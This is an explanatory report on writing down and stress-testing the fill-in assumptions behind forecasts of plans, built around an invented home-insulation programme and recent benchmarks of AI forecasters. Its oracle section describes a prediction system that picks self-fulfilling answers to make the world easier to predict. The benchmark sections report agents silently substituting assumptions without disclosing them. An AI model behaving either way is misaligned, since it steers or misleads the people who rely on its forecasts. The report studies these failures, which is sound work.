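# Disclosing and stress-testing the assumptions behind forecasts of plans that people will carry out

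## What a forecast of a plan leaves open

A plan forecast is a prediction of what will happen if named people or organisations carry out a given plan. Councils ask for such forecasts before they vote money for a programme, and companies ask for them before they commit to a factory. No plan specifies every detail of how it will be carried out, so the forecaster has to assume the rest: who does the work, when they start, how well they do it, and what they do when something goes wrong. Each of these assumptions is a fill-in choice. Forecasters may or may not disclose these choices, and a few of the choices can determine whether the forecast is of success or failure.

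To show which choices went into the forecast, the forecaster writes them down, someone checks that the written choices really produced the forecast, and someone reruns the forecast with different choices to see where the plan fails. This helps the reviewer, who must judge the forecast and decide whether the plan goes ahead.

### Who will bell the cat

In *Implementation*, a draft chapter for a handbook of systems analysis, Quade (1980) retold Aesop's fable of the mice in council. A young mouse proposes hanging a bell on the cat so that the mice will always hear her coming. The others applaud, until an old mouse points out that nobody has said who will put the bell on. The mice will probably be safe if the cat wears a bell, but forecasting what will happen if they try to carry out the plan also requires judging whether a mouse will reach the cat's neck, which the proposal doesn't address.

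The same chapter has a more realistic example. A city compares better buses, streetcars, an elevated line and a subway, and picks the subway. The study behind the decision can be detailed enough to rank the four options without settling which corner the station nearest city hall will go on. Someone has to choose, and the merchants who lose by the choice will protest. Commuters need car parks near the suburban stations, and the city may have to go to court for some of the land. A transport authority that has only ever run buses has to find people who know how to build a subway, and probably pay them more than its existing managers. For every option, Quade wanted the analyst to ask who has to do what, when and how. He accepted that some of this can wait until after the main decision, provided it would not change the order of the top two or three options. That is reasonable advice for ranking,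 but an adviser who must say whether the subway will open within five years can't postpone these questions, because the answer depends partly on any court cases over the car parks.

### An invented example

The rest of this report uses one invented example, in which every figure is made up. A city wants at least 8,000 homes insulated in 24 months. There are 30,000 eligible homes. The council asks an adviser what will happen if the city carries out the programme, and the adviser works with three lines of arithmetic:

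- Homes completed = the smaller of demand and capacity
- Demand = 30,000 eligible homes × take-up
- Capacity = crews × working months × homes per crew per month × share passing inspection

Take-up is the share of eligible households that accept the offer. The adviser assumes 35% take-up, 40 crews, 21 working months (three of the 24 go on hiring and contracts), 12 homes per crew per month and a 95% pass rate. Demand is 10,500 homes and capacity is 40 × 21 × 12 × 0.95 = 9,576. Capacity is smaller, so the adviser forecasts 9,576 homes, comfortably above the target, and shows the council only that number.

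Suppose a second adviser forecasts the same plan and changes only the take-up, to 25%. Demand falls to 7,500, and the programme misses its target however many crews the city hires. A third adviser keeps the 35% but expects the contracts to take eight months instead of three, which leaves 16 working months and a capacity of 7,296. All three advisers have read the plan and done the arithmetic correctly, but each has forecast a different implementation variant, meaning one complete and plausible way the city could carry out the plan. Until someone settles which variants are likely, the council's question has no single answer. Giving a range does not solve this, because the adviser still has to choose the values at either end.

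### World, conduct and wording

It helps to sort fill-in choices by what would settle them.

Some open questions concern facts about the world, such as how many households will accept free or subsidised insulation and whether suppliers can deliver enough material. The city could learn a good deal about these before work starts by running a survey or a pilot in one district. Take-up is human behaviour, but the households are not carrying out the plan, so for most purposes the adviser can estimate their response like any other fact.

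Others concern what the people carrying out the plan will do: how many crews the city hires, how soon it signs contracts, how fast and how carefully the crews work. No survey can measure these, because the people involved have not yet acted. The reviewer also has some control over them. A council that doubts the figure of 40 crews can write that number into the contract, but it cannot set take-up this way.

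It is easy to overestimate or underestimate how well people will carry out a plan. Quade, writing about a computerised system for ordering spare parts, described storekeepers who quietly ration scarce items, answer from experience when they should do a calculation, and record information later from memory when conditions are dirty. But they also often remember the right part number when the requisition has the wrong one. He wrote that more than one badly designed system had escaped collapse because its operators understood it better than its designer did. Similarly, an insulation installer working in a cramped loft may fill in the paperwork from memory that evening, but may also notice a leaking roof that the surveyor missed. An adviser who assumes that crews follow the manual exactly has made a choice about conduct, and it is not obvious whether that choice makes the forecast too optimistic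 or too pessimistic.

The remaining choices are about what the plan's words mean. "Insulated" could mean that a crew has finished the job or that an inspector has passed it. On the first reading, the adviser's forecast rises by 504 homes to 10,080, even though nobody does anything differently. "In 24 months" could run from the council's vote or from the first signed contract. More data will not settle these questions, so somebody has to ask the people who wrote the plan, and they may disagree with each other.

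Loose wording does the most damage when its meaning shifts between questions. In a written discussion from late 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky, two researchers who work on the dangers of advanced AI, discussed the case for optimism about the technology. Yudkowsky complained that its defenders keep their descriptions abstract. He said they picture a helpful AI system that hands people complete recipes for new technology when asked how powerful it would be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. He was attacking a position he dislikes, and the people he had in mind might well reject his description, but the problem is real and not specific to AI. The city's adviser may take "insulated" to mean a quick layer in the loft when estimating how many homes the programme will reach, but lofts and walls when estimating how much heating fuel it will save. Both answers can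 be sincere even though no single programme would deliver both results.

The 95% pass rate is a single figure, but it depends on the state of the housing, the care the crews take and what the inspectors count as a pass. A reviewer who wants to challenge it needs to know which of these the adviser had in mind.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and steering choices

A fill-in choice is optimistic if it makes the plan look more likely to succeed than the evidence supports, and pessimistic if it makes the plan look less likely to. Neither term implies bad faith, and both depend on a stated goal. High take-up is good for a council that wants 8,000 homes, but an assumption of 35% take-up may be pessimistic for a treasurer who pays a subsidy on each home and worries about the total bill.

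Steering means picking fill-in choices for their effect on the reader's decision rather than their likelihood. Suppose the surveys support anything from 25% to 40% take-up. An adviser who wants the programme to go ahead can write 35%, one who wants it dropped can write 25%, and both can defend the figure if the council asks. An honest adviser could also arrive at either figure, so readers cannot detect steering from the figure alone. They would need to know why the adviser chose it.

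People biased forecasts to steer decisions long before they had AI advisers. Quade warned against blaming the implementing organisation for every failure, partly because sponsors may deliberately underestimate cost and time to win the approval of other decision-makers. Those underestimates eventually show up as overruns. Steering with a pessimistic forecast is safer for whoever does it, because if a city rejects a housing plan, there is never a count of homes built under it to compare with the forecast.

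### How small risks multiply

Choices that are each modest can add up to a large error. *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973) gives the classic example, a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California. The agency was to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, a private company would lease the terminal and expand, and the expansion would bring permanent jobs for minority workers. As O'Toole (2011) summarised the case in *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was in place, local actors seemed supportive and there was little conflict. After several years, almost none of the plan had been carried out. Pressman and Wildavsky found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character". The project needed many approvals from many participants, who then had to keep to what they had agreed.

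They counted seventy agreements. If each has the same chance *p* of going through, and no agreement affects any other, the chance that all of them go through is *p*⁷⁰. That is about 49% when *p* is 99%, and about 3% when *p* is 95%. At 95%, fourteen agreements are enough to bring the chance of success below one half.

Few advisers would list a 95% chance as a risk. But an adviser who leaves the seventy approvals out of the forecast in effect treats each one as certain. Small changes in quantities compound as probabilities do. Capacity in the insulation example depends on only four factors: the crews, the working months, the homes per crew and the pass rate. Lowering each by 5%, which would alarm no one on its own, cuts capacity by almost 19%, to about 7,800, and changes the forecast from success to failure.

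Some federal programmes plainly work, though hardly any would if the seventy-agreement calculation were right in general. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, kept the probability theory but changed its inputs. Real implementers ask again when refused, bundle several approvals into one negotiation, win over early supporters whose agreement brings in others, and cut the policy down so that it needs fewer approvals. Allowing for these tactics markedly improves the calculated odds of success. The figures below are illustrations, not Bowen's own, and start from the same seventy agreements, each 95% likely.

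| What the implementers do | Calculation | Chance that everything goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once for each approval | 0.95⁷⁰ | 3% |
| Ask a second time after any refusal | (1 − 0.05²)⁷⁰ | 84% |
| Bundle the seventy into ten packages | 0.95¹⁰ | 60% |
| Win ten early supporters, after which the other sixty agree with a chance of 99.5% each | 0.95¹⁰ × 0.995⁶⁰ | 44% |
| Halve the number of approvals needed | 0.95³⁵ | 17% |

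The 84% is too high because it is calculated as if a second request were independent of the first, whereas an agency that refused for a lasting reason will probably refuse again. It also leaves out the time a second request takes. In a programme with a 24-month deadline, an approval that arrives in month nine may be of little use. The 3% is too low because it leaves out second requests altogether. What people do after a refusal affects the forecast more than changing the 95% to 94% or 96% would.

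Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, criticised the model more severely. He concluded that the supposed proof depends on its assumptions and computations, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how implementation works. O'Toole thought that the book told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. These criticisms seem right, so nobody should quote 3% as the success rate of public programmes. The arithmetic still holds for any plan that really needs many separate things to go right, but it lacks observed values. Research has moved some way towards supplying them. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, described scholars in several fields who had begun to study the variables that come between a government's intentions and its performance.

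The insulation formula has a similar gap. The adviser who wrote it counted every home that fails inspection as lost, perhaps without noticing the assumption. If the crews go back and fix the faults, as they surely would, the city recovers most of those 504 homes, but the repairs take crew time.

### Advisers that only predict

Several people have proposed AI systems that would predict or advise and leave all action to humans. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for what he called "tool AI", software that works out which action would score best on some measure and shows the result to a user, much as a mapping program shows a route that the driver may ignore. Yudkowsky replied the same year that this removes less of the danger than it seems to, because the software must still search through possible futures to find its plan, and the user may be unable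 to tell a good plan from a bad one.

Shah and Yudkowsky returned to the point nine years later, when discussing a suggestion that a general AI system might only state plans and never execute them. Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement in this. He held that a plan powerful enough to matter is still dangerous when humans carry it out, and that a system whose plans are too weak to have large consequences is nearly useless. Shah thought the restriction would help somewhat. He argued that a stated plan could end in catastrophe only if it were so complicated that the people carrying it out did not realise where it led, and he saw a non-trivial chance that such safeguards would hold long enough to be useful. Much of their disagreement is about how much a human reader can see in a plan before acting on it. The reader needs to see the fill-in choices too, and an AI adviser given a one-page plan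 has the same gaps to fill as a human adviser, whether or not anyone asks it to list them.

Forecasts, whether by people or AI systems, can also change the outcome, because people read them and act on them. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, discusses this problem for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. Suppose a widely trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, and they rise because people buy. Had it predicted a fall, people would have sold and prices would have fallen. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Worse, developers who reward an oracle for accuracy alone may end up with one that picks whichever answer makes the world easier to predict.

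One proposed remedy is to have the oracle forecast as though nobody would read the answer. Developers could hide a small random share of its predictions until the outcome is known, and train it on those alone. This is slow and expensive, and the hiding is imperfect because users who want an answer will ask again in other words. A more basic problem for plan forecasts is that the reviewer has asked for the forecast in order to act on it.

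If the city publishes the forecast of 9,576, installers may hire more staff because the programme looks sound. The programme manager, believing there is a margin of 1,576 homes, may stop chasing a late contractor. A published forecast of 7,500 might instead lead a worried council to pay for an advertising campaign that raises take-up above the forecast. How people respond to the forecast is another choice about conduct, so the adviser should say whether 9,576 is the expected number if nobody acts on the forecast or if everybody has read it.

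## How AI forecasters fill the gaps when nobody asks

There is only indirect evidence on how AI advisers settle the details that a plan leaves open. Researchers have tested how language models handle incomplete questions, judge the chance of success, estimate the cost of their own work and predict the effect of a change, but seldom on a plan that somebody else will carry out. Most of the models tested came out before the summer of 2026, and developers have released newer ones since, so the figures below describe only the models named with them.

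### Answering instead of asking

An adviser who finds a gap can ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, measured how often AI models do this. They tested ten older models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including two Claude 3.5 and two Qwen2.5 models, on 1,000 factual questions. Of these, 575 had more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But they nearly always answered when the prompt contained only the question. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made every model less likely to ask.

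The 60% to 80% probably overstates the models' skill. Most of them did noticeably worse at recognising clear questions as clear, so part of the apparent skill is a readiness to call anything ambiguous once the prompt raises the possibility. Human annotators also often attributed the ambiguity to scope, meaning how broad an answer the question calls for, such as whether "insulated" covers lofts alone or lofts and walls. The models seldom did. Su and Cardie suspect that training discourages models from voicing doubts by rewarding direct answers, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

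If the model guesses wrong about Annie, the user has to ask one follow-up question. A wrong guess wastes more work when the model spends many steps searching and then writes a long report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, using deep research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. They first collected 176 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a question to an agent and added something missing from their first attempt. The missing information was usually the scope (a period, place or population), the exact technical term, or a preference about the answer. They then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets and gave both versions to three agents. An AI judge scored every answer against the original, complete question.

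The table gives the results on ResearchQA, one of the test sets. The last three columns describe what the agents did once all three kinds of information were gone.

| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, details removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
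| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

Much of the fall in scores was unavoidable, because no agent can recover a detail that the question no longer contains. The last column is more worrying, because it shows how often agents gave no sign of noticing that a detail was missing. They noticed more often on another test set, DeepResearch Bench, but still gave no sign of it in 48% to 80% of runs.

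One question in the study asked about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu's answer shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Wen and colleagues could check the citations of two agents, and the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly when details were missing. It stayed near 50% for DR Tulu and near 70% for GPT-5.4. A reviewer who checked only the citations could therefore miss that a report answered a different question.

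The replacements may have come from what the models learned in training. In the search logs, when details were missing, the agents used more search terms that had not appeared in the user's question, earlier searches or any document they had already found. Wen and colleagues attribute these terms to training. The agents also retrieved more new documents, but did not draw on them more when writing later searches. If an adviser behaves this way with the insulation plan, the "typical" take-up it assumes may come from whatever programmes were common in its training data, and reading more documents may not correct it.

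In three of the four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse, because the agents themselves determined which runs contained one. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents overlook may be mild and easy to guess correctly, while the gaps they notice are those where the user's meaning is really in doubt, which seems likely. The score also doesn't measure how disclosure helps the reader, such as a council that reads "assuming lofts only" and can reply that it meant walls too.

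### Asking about success and failure separately

If models fill gaps silently, a reviewer would like to know whether they lean towards good outcomes when they do it. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, devised a test that needs no knowledge of what really happened. They ask a model for the probability that something succeeds and, separately, for the probability that it fails. The two answers should add up to 100. Their measure is:

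Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the answer about failure. In one scenario, a student who has attended most classes is preparing for an exam. GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance that the student would pass and a 20% chance that the student would fail. The second answer implies an 80% chance of passing, so Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. The model's average Skew across all scenarios was +10.0.

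The 60 scenarios, including one about rebates for home insulation, covered everyday life, study, health, business, work projects and public policy, and none included a base rate. Of 16 models from eight developers, 14 had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. They call the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic.

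The measure does not fully support those labels. Skew can be rearranged as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it is positive whenever the two answers add up to more than 100, regardless of which is too high. The average answers of six models, from a smaller set of runs, show the problem (small mismatches are due to rounding).

| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
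| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Haiku counts as an optimist even though it rated failure as clearly more likely than success, and so does Gemini Pro. Both models tend to give a higher probability to whichever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama describe GPT-5.4-mini as inflating both answers, and they state that Skew measures inconsistency, not error against real outcomes. For example, a model that gave 90% for success and 10% for failure on a plan with an even chance of success would have a Skew of zero.

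The paired questions are still worth asking. Suppose the city's AI adviser gives a 70% chance that the programme reaches 8,000 homes and, in a fresh conversation, a 45% chance that it falls short. The two answers add up to 115%, so the skew is +15, and the adviser's forecast of success is either 70% or 55% depending on how the council words its question. A reviewer who knows nothing about insulation can find this inconsistency in a few minutes. The test will not identify the fill-in choices behind either number, and an adviser that consistently assumes every contractor arrives on time will pass it.

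Several variations on the test suggest how to brief such an adviser. When the scenario stated the base rate, such as a course admitting 25% of applicants, every model repeated the figure and Skew disappeared. Copying a number is easy, so this mainly confirms that the inconsistency arises when a model has to produce its own estimate. It's one reason to supply base rates from past projects. A warning about optimism helped less. It lowered GPT-5.4's average estimate from 49.5 to 46.0, offsetting about a third of that model's Skew. No other model received the warning.

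One extra sentence of context had a larger effect. With GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, a favourable sentence raised estimates by 13 to 15 points and an unfavourable one lowered them by 7 to 10. Some change is justified, since a student who has already solved several practice questions is more likely to pass. But whoever writes the brief chooses the context, so a sponsor who mentions the programme manager's long experience and leaves out the contractor who went bankrupt last year could move the forecast by 20 points without writing anything false.

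The form of the request matters too. In a smaller trial, Cho and Koshiyama had models rate how strongly they would recommend acting and how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six of seven models now had a negative Skew. GPT-5.4's fell from +10.0 to −37.4, meaning that its two ratings added up to about 63 instead of 100, so it tended to avoid recommending either course. A council that asks "Should we go ahead?" may therefore get a more cautious answer than one that asks "Will it work?" about the same plan.

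Much also depends on which model the council uses, and a council that consults only one won't see how much the models disagree. On the policy scenarios, average Skew was +11.0 for GPT-5.4 and −11.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences between models accounted for over a third of the variation, and differences between subject areas for very little. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. They found that this training lowered Skew in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs.

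### Optimism about their own work

The OptimismBench scenarios have no real outcomes, so they cannot show whether a forecast was too high. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts with real outcomes by asking AI agents to forecast the budget needed for tasks they had already carried out. They first recorded each agent working with no budget limit. Then they replayed the record up to each step and asked the same model to give a range for the budget it still needed or say that it could not finish. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that needed web searches, repairs to real software, and a simulated warehouse that the agent managed for 24 weeks.

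The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high. The best result was Gemini's on the warehouse task, where about half of its ranges contained the true figure. Models that were good at a task did not always estimate its cost well. Opus completed 72% of the software repairs, but only 30% of its ranges contained the true cost.

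The models were also slow to rate failing tasks as infeasible. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the budget. Stopping each run as soon as the model rated the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the computation spent on failed runs, but it would also have ended a few runs that would have succeeded.

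Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears in both studies. It had the most negative Skew of the 16 models in OptimismBench, but it underestimated its remaining budget in all four of these tasks, by less than most models did. A reviewer who chose it for its pessimism could therefore still get optimistic forecasts.

It is uncertain how far this applies to human plans. An agent that underestimates how much computing it will use may be better at estimating a city's hiring costs, because people have written a great deal about them. The warehouse is the closest of the four to an ordinary plan. Lin and colleagues compared the models' forecasts for it with a simple calculation, the average spending per turn so far multiplied by the number of turns left. The calculation often did as well as the models on total money spent, but the models were usually better on warehouse space. A council can easily make the same comparison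 once it has figures for the first few months.

### Predicting what a change will do

A plan forecast also has to predict the effect of an action correctly, which can depend on how people respond to it. In a study of day-care centres, fining parents who collected their children late led to more lateness, because parents began to treat the fine as the price of extra time. A forecaster who assumed that people avoid fines would have predicted less lateness.

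In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the day-care fines and 39 other policies with published results. Each model saw each case ten times under each of five prompts, for 8,000 trials in all, and 79.6% of the answers were correct. The models scored 98.7% on the 14 yes-or-no cases, but "no" was the right answer in at least 13 of them, so always answering "no" would have scored about 93%. On the other 26 cases, where the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, they scored 69.3%, with GPT-5.2 at 94.3% and GPT-4.1 at 51.7%. Only 39% of answers on the day-care fines were correct.

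Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points on cases with an expected result, but by only 13.8 points on cases with a surprising one. The sorting into expected and surprising is rough, since three people who checked it agreed only moderately well, and without special prompting the models did about as well on either kind. A false hint had a much larger effect. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on the 26 cases fell from 72% to 34%, about the same as guessing. All 40 results are prominent enough that the models had probably seen them in training, which would not help with a new plan.

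*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests predictions about events that no model can have read about by using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts what will happen later. The experimenters can also copy the saved game, change one thing, play the copy forward and see what the change did. They tried two changes, switching a civilisation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury.

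They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Nine models, including GPT-5.1, o3, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all scored better after they were told of the change and revised their forecasts. The gains were small, ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

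A separate trial with Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, seems to contradict this result. Its Brier score was 0.169 for ordinary forecasts and 0.165 when the prompt contained a condition that changed nothing, but 0.360 after the real switch to a republic, which is considerably worse than answering 50% every time. According to the appendix, Lee and colleagues calculate a gain by scoring both the original and the revised forecast against events in the altered game. A gain therefore means that revising helped, even if the altered game is still much harder to predict than the original one. If the 0.169 comes from the unaltered game, the results are compatible, because the switch made the forecasts much worse and revising them recovered some of the loss. But Lee and colleagues do not specify which game it comes from, so Opus 4.5 may have revised badly where the others revised well.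 They present both trials as demonstrations, and neither is strong evidence.

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in the same game, with eleven kinds of change and eleven models, including the more recent Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared the shift in each model's forecast with the actual shift. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction that the change will have no effect scores 0. Most models got the direction right more often than chance, but nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 on size, meaning their errors were more than 30% larger than if they had ignored the change.

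The reason was that the models overreacted to edits with little or no bearing on the outcome. Each real change was matched with one of these placebo edits, and the models moved their forecasts as much for the placebos as for the real changes. Better information helped, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached +0.13 when it had tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Chance variation between runs limited the highest achievable score to about +0.39.

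The exact scores will not transfer to city projects, because Freeciv's players follow fixed rules and city contractors do not, but the placebo test is easy to reuse. In the invented insulation programme, lengthening the contract stage from three months to eight cuts capacity by 24%. A council could ask its AI adviser to revise the forecast for that delay and then, in a fresh conversation, for a change in the colour of the installers' vans. If the second revision is close to the first, the council has learned little about the effect of the delay.

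## Drawing up the assumption register

An assumption register is a table with one row for each fill-in choice. Each row gives the value the forecaster chose, the range of other plausible values, the basis for the choice and its effect on the forecast. Filling in the table is fairly quick, but finding the choices is harder because human and AI advisers often make them without noticing.

### From the plan to a list of choices

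The adviser splits the plan into steps and asks, for each one, who will do it, when, how much they will do, and what happens if it goes wrong. Quade wanted analysts to ask roughly the first three questions. The fourth matters at least as much, because what people do after a setback can change a forecast more than the chance of the setback does, as in the Oakland calculation. The adviser then records every answer that would change the forecast if it were different. Finally, the adviser marks the load-bearing assumptions, whose failure would change the plan or the verdict on it.

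Here are the four questions applied to the invented insulation programme, with the answers behind the first adviser's forecast of 9,576 homes.

| Step | Who | When | How much | If it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire crews and sign contracts | City purchasing office | Months 1–3 | 40 crews | Nobody replaces a crew that leaves |
| Sign up households | Programme staff | Before the crews need them | 35% of 30,000 homes | Nobody makes a second offer |
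| Insulate homes | Contractors' crews | Months 4–24 | 12 homes per crew per month | Crews never make up lost time |
| Inspect the work | City inspectors | Straight after each job | 95% pass | Failed homes never count |

The adviser chose the numbers deliberately. The answers in the last column come from the formula, which has no term for replacement crews, second offers or repairs. The names in the second column do not affect the arithmetic, so the register can omit them, although a reviewer who doubts a number will want to know whom to ask.

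### What each row should record

Best Practice and Impact's *Assumptions and decision log guide*, a draft for UK government analysts, includes a template with seventeen fields for each assumption. Three of them locate the assumption: an identification number, the numbers of any other assumptions it depends on, and the place in the document or computer code where the analyst applies it, down to the line. Six cover its content:

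- a description in plain English
- the basis, meaning why the assumption matters and why it is reasonable
- a numerical value, if it can have one
- a range around that value
- links to supporting analysis
- the project documents that deal with the assumption

Five more fields record who reviewed the assumption inside the team, which outside expert reviewed it, the dates of both reviews and when the next one is due. The last three fields rate the assumption's quality as red, amber or green, and its sensitivity (how strongly the result depends on it) and risk as low, medium or high. In Best Practice and Impact's *Sample assumptions log*, green means current, validated data, a robust method and a narrow range. Red means an unclear source, old data or a range that is wide or unknown. Analysts should normally lower the quality rating if they would not be surprised to find the value off by 50%.

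The sample is a filled-in draft log of eleven assumptions about university data. It has some of the faults that a reviewer should look for, and its colour ratings don't reveal them. Only one row has a numerical value, a correlation of 0.7 ± 0.1. Two rows are rated green with "Team opinion" as their whole basis, though they also have placeholders for supporting statistics. Assumptions 2 and 9 depend on each other. One green row with low sensitivity has a higher risk score (medium) than another green row with medium sensitivity (low).

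*The AQuA Book*, the UK government's main guidance on the quality of analysis, also recommends that a log describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off (Government Analysis Function, 2025). Analysts who do not follow this recommendation have to explain why. A stricter rule is that the person who formally checks the analysis must not be the person who did it, however quick or simple the work. If an AI adviser drafts the insulation register, someone else has to check it.

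UK analysts keep a separate log for decisions about the analysis, such as counting only homes that pass inspection. That suits a large team, but a council judging one forecast is better off with everything in one table.

### Choices that the adviser did not make

The council may already have made some of the choices. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, calls these ground rules in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide*. Ground rules are standards the parties have agreed or conditions someone in authority has set. Assumptions are judgements the analyst makes where no ground rule exists. The UK log puts both in one list.

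The distinction is useful for questions of wording. If the council states that "insulated" means inspected and that the 24 months start with its vote, those become ground rules, and the adviser no longer has to guess. The distinction is less useful for conduct, because a council can tell its adviser to assume 40 crews without making it more likely that 40 will turn up. GAO similarly warns that people outside a programme often set its completion date before anyone has analysed whether the date is feasible. A register should therefore show who set each value and give a range even for values that came from the council.

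GAO also lists topics that every estimate should cover, including the schedule, limits on funding or staff, labour rates, inflation and support from other agencies. An adviser can check a draft register against this list to find missing rows. The check will not catch every assumption specific to one part of a programme, and these are the most uncertain kind, according to GAO's *Global and Element-Specific Ground Rules and Assumptions*, an online version of the same material.

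Outsiders could check the US Navy's estimate for its Columbia-class submarines because the Navy had recorded and disclosed its labour assumptions as well as the total cost. The Navy put the cost of twelve submarines at $115 billion and assumed that building the first would take 12 million hours of labour. After adjusting for weight, that was 17% less than the first submarine of the earlier Virginia class had needed. GAO concluded in 2019 that the efficiencies behind the figure were either unsubstantiated or unprecedented. For the class as a whole, the Navy assumed a 19% reduction, but the Congressional Budget Office thought 8% more likely.

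One reason GAO gives for writing down assumptions is to present "a convincing picture to people who might be skeptical". But a neat register can make reviewers trust a forecast more than they should.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) defined an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's plans or operations. They called an assumption important if its failure would force the organisation to change those plans significantly. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title replaced "important" with "load-bearing". An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers.

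Dewar's example is a plan for a romantic dinner. The plan assumes that the other person is available, and that assumption is load-bearing whoever they are. It is vulnerable for a first date but fairly safe for a spouse's birthday. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable need the most attention, and the rest of the method consists of watching them, protecting them and preparing for their failure.

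An assumption can matter a great deal without being load-bearing. Dewar and colleagues did not count "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" as important, even though the Army had spent heavily on preparing for it, because its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone. They did count the assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would be effective, because the planned way of fighting relied on them.

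This test removes most trivial entries. A register could include the assumptions that the city will still exist in two years and that homes will still lose heat through their roofs, but no plausible event would overturn either. The test also helps shorten lists that are too long to read. Dewar and colleagues gave no firm limit, though they thought 2,000 assumptions clearly too many. They advised including too much at first, judging which assumptions are vulnerable, and only then dropping those with the lowest risk (importance multiplied by the chance of failure). They also wanted an organisation's leaders to take part in any cut, since removing an assumption removes options that the leaders might have wanted. This matters more with an AI adviser, which can write 200 rows in a minute, so that readers may miss a doubtful one at row 140. The council should at least be able to see what the adviser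 dropped.

### The insulation register

Here is a register for the first adviser's forecast. Everything in it is invented, including the bases. The adviser could find better ranges in the records of similar programmes.

| Fill-in choice | Value | Range | Basis | Depends on | Quality | Forecast at low end / high end | Load-bearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Take-up | 35% | 28–45% | Survey in one district | – | Amber | 8,400 / 9,576 | Yes |
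| 2. Crews | 40 | 34–42 | Letters from three contractors | – | Amber | 8,140 / 10,055 | Yes |
| 3. Working months | 21 | 18–22 | City's own timetable | 2 | Red | 8,208 / 10,032 | Yes |
| 4. Homes per crew per month | 12 | 10.5–13 | One contractor's records | 2 | Amber | 8,379 / 10,374 | Yes |
| 5. Pass rate | 95% | 85–97% | Adviser's opinion | 4 | Red | 8,568 / 9,778 | Not if crews repair faults |

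In all four rows that determine capacity, the adviser's value is closer to the top of the range than to the bottom, which the council could not have seen from the single figure of 9,576. Using the middle of every range instead (38 crews, 20 months, 11.75 homes and a 91% pass rate) gives a capacity of about 8,126, barely above the target of 8,000. The middle of a range is not always the best estimate, but the adviser should have to explain why all four values are on the favourable side.

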